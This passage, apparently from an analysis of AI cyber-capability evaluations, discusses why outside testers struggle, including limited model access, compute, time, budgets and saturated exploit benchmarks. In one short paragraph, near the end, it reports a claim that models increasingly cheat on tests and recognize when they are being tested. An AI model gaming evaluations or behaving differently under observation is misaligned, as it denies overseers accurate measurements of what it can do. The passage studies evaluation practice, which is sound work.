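It is also unclear whether computing costs more than labor. At an assumed $150 an hour, producing the exploits for CVE-Bench's 40 targets would cost $30,000 to $144,000. That is about as much as running all of ExploitBench's tests, and CVE-Bench's web applications are easier to exploit than a browser.

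Lack of access is a better rival explanation, because evaluators can't run even a perfect test on a model they can't get. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI didn't get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Later that month, according to Politico's sources, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published its article.

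Access varies by model and by tester. AISI tested Astra before its release. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Astra and Mythos 5 by September 10, according to Bénin Web TV's *IA : l'ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but by then Astra had been out for a week. An evaluator who gets a model after its release can still inform defenders but cannot influence the decision to release it.

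Evaluators are short of time partly because their access to models is limited. Lee and Brumley say that an entire arm of ExploitBench takes only a few hours with enough simultaneous connections, but Axios reports that outside testers often share one connection with strict usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says the short deadlines, limited connections and high costs arise because developers grant access voluntarily, which gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with them.

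Even with faster connections, people would still need time to adjust the tools and read the records. Chan also says that models increasingly cheat and recognize when someone is testing them. Checking for either behavior takes longer than calculating a score.

Money and staff also matter, especially in government. The US testing center CAISI, now called CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its entire budget would pay for about 400 tests the size of Mythos Preview's primary arm, or 100 to 200 zero-days at Canal's prices. The Associated Press also reports that the center had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research.

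The best evidence that design is an obstacle, and not just access, computing power or time, is that OpenAI and Anthropic also ran out of hard tests. Both have unrestricted access to their own models, far more computing power than any outside evaluator, and considerable control over their release dates. Yet Anthropic replaced Cybench and then CyberGym within months, and OpenAI had to build a new set of bugs and hire experts to find out what Astra could do.

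For an outside evaluator, getting access to a new model is often more urgent than building new tests. ExploitGym and FrontierCyber still have plenty of unsolved tasks, so an institute with enough time and a good connection to the model could learn a lot about it with existing tests. Governments could improve outside testing quickly by negotiating earlier access and higher usage limits. But new graders, proven exploits and secure laboratories take months to prepare, so someone has to start building them while the current tests are still hard.
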